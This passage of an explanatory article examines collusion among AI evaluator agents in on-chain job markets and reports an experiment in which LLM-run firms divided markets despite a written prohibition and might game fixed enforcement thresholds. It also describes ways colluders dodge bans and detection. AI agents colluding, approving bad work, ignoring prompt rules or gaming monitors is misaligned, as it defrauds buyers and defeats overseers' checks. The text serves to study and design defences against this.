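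A contract can check that the seller and the evaluator have different addresses, but not that they have different owners. In the discussion of Crapis and colleagues' draft, another developer proposed drawing the evaluator at random from a pool of accounts that have deposited money. The buyer could then no longer appoint itself as evaluator, and a dishonest seller would have to wait until the draw picked one of its own accounts.

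The developer built this on the trial network. Accounts with larger deposits are more likely to be drawn, and new accounts become eligible after about 24 hours. If the draw picks the buyer's or seller's address, the contract tries again, up to five times in all, and then cancels the assignment. Cancelling after the first such draw would have penalised an innocent buyer, and unlimited redraws might never end in a small pool.

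The address check does not detect a seller's other accounts. A seller whose hidden accounts hold 5% of the deposits would have one of them drawn as evaluator for about 5% of its jobs. In the developer's test run, described in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, the contract also chose the evaluator before the seller submitted its work. A seller could therefore deliver junk only when one of its own accounts had been drawn. Drawing the evaluator after submission would prevent this. ERC-8183 requires an evaluator address when the buyer creates the job, but that address can belong to a contract that picks the evaluators later.

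Several developers also want an outside service to estimate whether two addresses are independent. *ERC-8210* (Wang and co-authors, 2026), a draft standard for compensating people when jobs go wrong, includes an interface for such services. A service returns a verdict, a confidence level and its evidence, such as shared funding, accounts created around the same time, frequent dealings or signs of common ownership. If the service has no information, it must report zero confidence, and markets must then ignore the verdict. Treating unknown accounts as colluding would punish honest newcomers and reward attackers who fabricate a history.

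An attacker with money can get around such evidence. One critic in the *ERC-8210* discussion, who had written a related standard, argued that anyone willing to forfeit a $10,000 job would pay to age accounts and route money through an intermediary. Honest owners might also look connected, for example if they bought their tokens from the same exchange. Independence scores therefore seem better suited to starting an investigation than to settling it.

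### Who judges

The ERC-8183 draft by Crapis and colleagues excludes dispute resolution, so an evaluator's decision can't be appealed. It suggests reputation systems or deposits for valuable jobs. Its example contract pays evaluators only when they approve work. With fees of 5% each for the platform and the evaluator, approving a $1,000 job earns each of them $50, and rejecting it earns them nothing. The evaluator therefore has a reason to approve bad work even without a bribe, and a platform that removes a busy seller loses income. Paying evaluators the same fee for a rejection would remove their incentive to approve bad work, but the platform would still profit from keeping the seller.

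Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who tune evaluators for performance should not also set detection thresholds or decide sanctions, and that outsiders should review the system periodically. Human reviewers cannot examine every vote in a large market, so they would have to concentrate on serious cases such as permanent bans.

*ERC-8210* would add a judge above the evaluator. An agent locks up its own money against a job, and a "claims resolver" decides whether to pay someone who claims a loss. In the *ERC-8210* discussion, the draft's developers suggest that the first resolvers have a public track record, published criteria and a deposit of at least five times the largest claim they can judge. Others could challenge their rulings. The developers acknowledge that agents won't lock up money until credible resolvers exist, and that resolvers won't join until there are claims to judge.

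The same critic found a deeper problem with what triggers a claim. The original draft allowed a claim only after a failed job, a formal dispute or a payment that never arrived. If the seller and evaluator collude, they record the job as complete, so none of these happens. By July 2026, the developers had added a type of claim for collusion where no dispute is raised, though only in draft code. It relies on an outside independence service, and somebody entitled to make a claim still has to notice the fraud.

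Another participant proposed requiring an independent certificate before payment. If the contract insists on one, a missing certificate would stop the payment instead of passing unnoticed. An appeal in the case of the four evaluators should similarly rest on something other than another vote, because a larger panel drawn from the same pool could repeat a shared mistake or include more of the coalition.

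### Banning an account, a model or an owner

If the evidence is strong enough, the operator can impose sanctions in stages. Idowu and colleagues describe confining an agent to low-value work, suspending it for a fixed time, and excluding it permanently. They add that nobody has defined how much an agent must change to count as a new one, so a slightly retrained copy may escape a ban. The effect of banning an evaluator depends on what exactly the operator bans.

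| Target of the ban | How colluders can avoid it | Who else it may punish |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Register another account | An honest agent that later takes over the account |
| Model | Switch to another model | Honest evaluators running the same model |
| Owner | Register through someone else | The owner's honest evaluators |

The agent behind a permanent account can change, as a draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal notes. The draft proposes proving that whichever agent performs an action is qualified, instead of proving which agent it is. An evaluation market could apply this by checking the model and instructions behind each vote. That would stop an owner from building a good reputation with one evaluator and then substituting another, but it would not reveal an agreement between two qualified evaluators.

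### Past results and compensation

The operator also has to decide what to do about the four evaluators' earlier votes. If three of the approvals in a 6–3 vote came from suspects, discarding them leaves a 3–3 tie. That doesn't show that the work was bad, and a seller who delivered good work should keep its payment even if colluders approved it.

Suppose the four voted on 400 earlier jobs, and removing their votes would change 60 results. If an expert review costs $200, reviewing all 400 jobs would cost $80,000, more than twice the $36,000 the four had deposited. Reviewing only the 60 would cost $12,000 but would miss bad work that honest evaluators had also approved by mistake.

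The seller may not have been involved either. RNWY, a service that scores agents' trustworthiness, considered discarding suspicious reviews instead of penalising the agents that received them. Its developer said in the *ERC-8210* discussion that fake reviews are almost free, so if they led to penalties, an attacker could use them to lower other agents' scores. A coalition could likewise approve a competitor's bad work to make the competitor look corrupt.

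Buyers cannot reverse a completed payment under ERC-8183, so compensation has to come from deposits or other reserves. Paying confiscated deposits to whoever complains would encourage false claims. The critic of *ERC-8210* chose to destroy confiscated deposits in their own system, and acknowledged in the proposal's thread that less misconduct would be found because nobody earns anything by looking for it. A compromise would be to compensate buyers only for losses that a review confirms and destroy the rest of the deposit. Buyers could still exaggerate their losses, but neither they nor the operator would profit from a larger confiscation.

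### Enforced rules and written instructions

All of this takes far more work than adding a line that forbids collusion to each evaluator's prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a line works, although its agents ran companies and did not evaluate work. Each simulated market had two firms and two products, and the firms repeatedly chose how much of each product to make. They could compete in both products or divide the market, with each firm dominating one product. The researchers graded how severely the firms divided the market, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), against a competitive benchmark.

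One version had no rule against collusion, and in another the firms' prompts prohibited it. In the third, a program compared public market data with fixed thresholds and could issue warnings, suspensions or fines, which started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. The researchers ran each version 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Version | Average grade | Runs with strong or severe division | Runs with severe division |
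|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced the average grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini firms. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

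The program rarely used suspension, its strongest penalty. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

The experiment can't show that the penalties alone made the difference. Firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, so feedback may have contributed. The program penalised much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms might have reduced those patterns while coordinating in other ways. Total profits were 16% lower than without a rule, but fines account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

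Enforcement would also be harder with evaluators. An economist can calculate what two competing firms would produce, whereas an operator has to estimate how often honest evaluators would make the same mistakes. At least one firm was sanctioned in 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement, but the researchers do not report how many sanctions were undeserved. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a prompt when evaluators can gain by ignoring it.

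### The legal position in October 2026

Competition law offers the closest legal comparison, but it usually requires more than matching behaviour. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement, and courts do not treat parallel conduct alone as proof of one. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. But in the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct does not prove such a practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. For AI evaluators, a shared blind spot is nearly always another plausible explanation.

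Messages can matter legally even without an explicit deal. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements. The European Commission required the companies to stop publishing them but did not impose a fine. By analogy, competition law might apply more easily to evaluators that signal their verdicts to one another than to evaluators that learn the same habit without communicating. It is also uncertain whether a false approval would count as a restriction of competition.

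Competition law is especially ill-suited to a single owner with nine accounts, because it generally treats businesses under common control as one business, which cannot conspire with itself. Fraud or contract law would be a more natural basis for a claim. Idowu and colleagues describe certificates in which human bidders declare that they have not consulted their competitors. A market could similarly require evaluators' owners to declare their other accounts and any payments from sellers, since a false declaration would be easier to prove than a secret agreement about a vote.

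Responsibility for collusion is also unsettled. An AI agent has no legal personality, so blame could fall on the company that built the model, the owner who deployed it or the platform that organised the vote. It is fairly clear who is responsible when an owner deliberately set up a ring, but not when evaluators learned the habit from a platform's feedback.

No AI law, technical standard in force or audit scheme appears to deal specifically with colluding AI evaluators. The EU's AI Act emphasises traceability and documentation, which could help preserve evidence where the Act applies, but these are not rules on how evaluators may coordinate. The collusion claim in *ERC-8210* comes closer, but the proposal is still a voluntary draft and the claim mainly concerns one party secretly filling two roles in a job. For now, a market has to define collusion, the standard of proof and the right of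 appeal in its own terms of service. A market that lets owners register anonymously may have no way to enforce those terms beyond taking their deposit.
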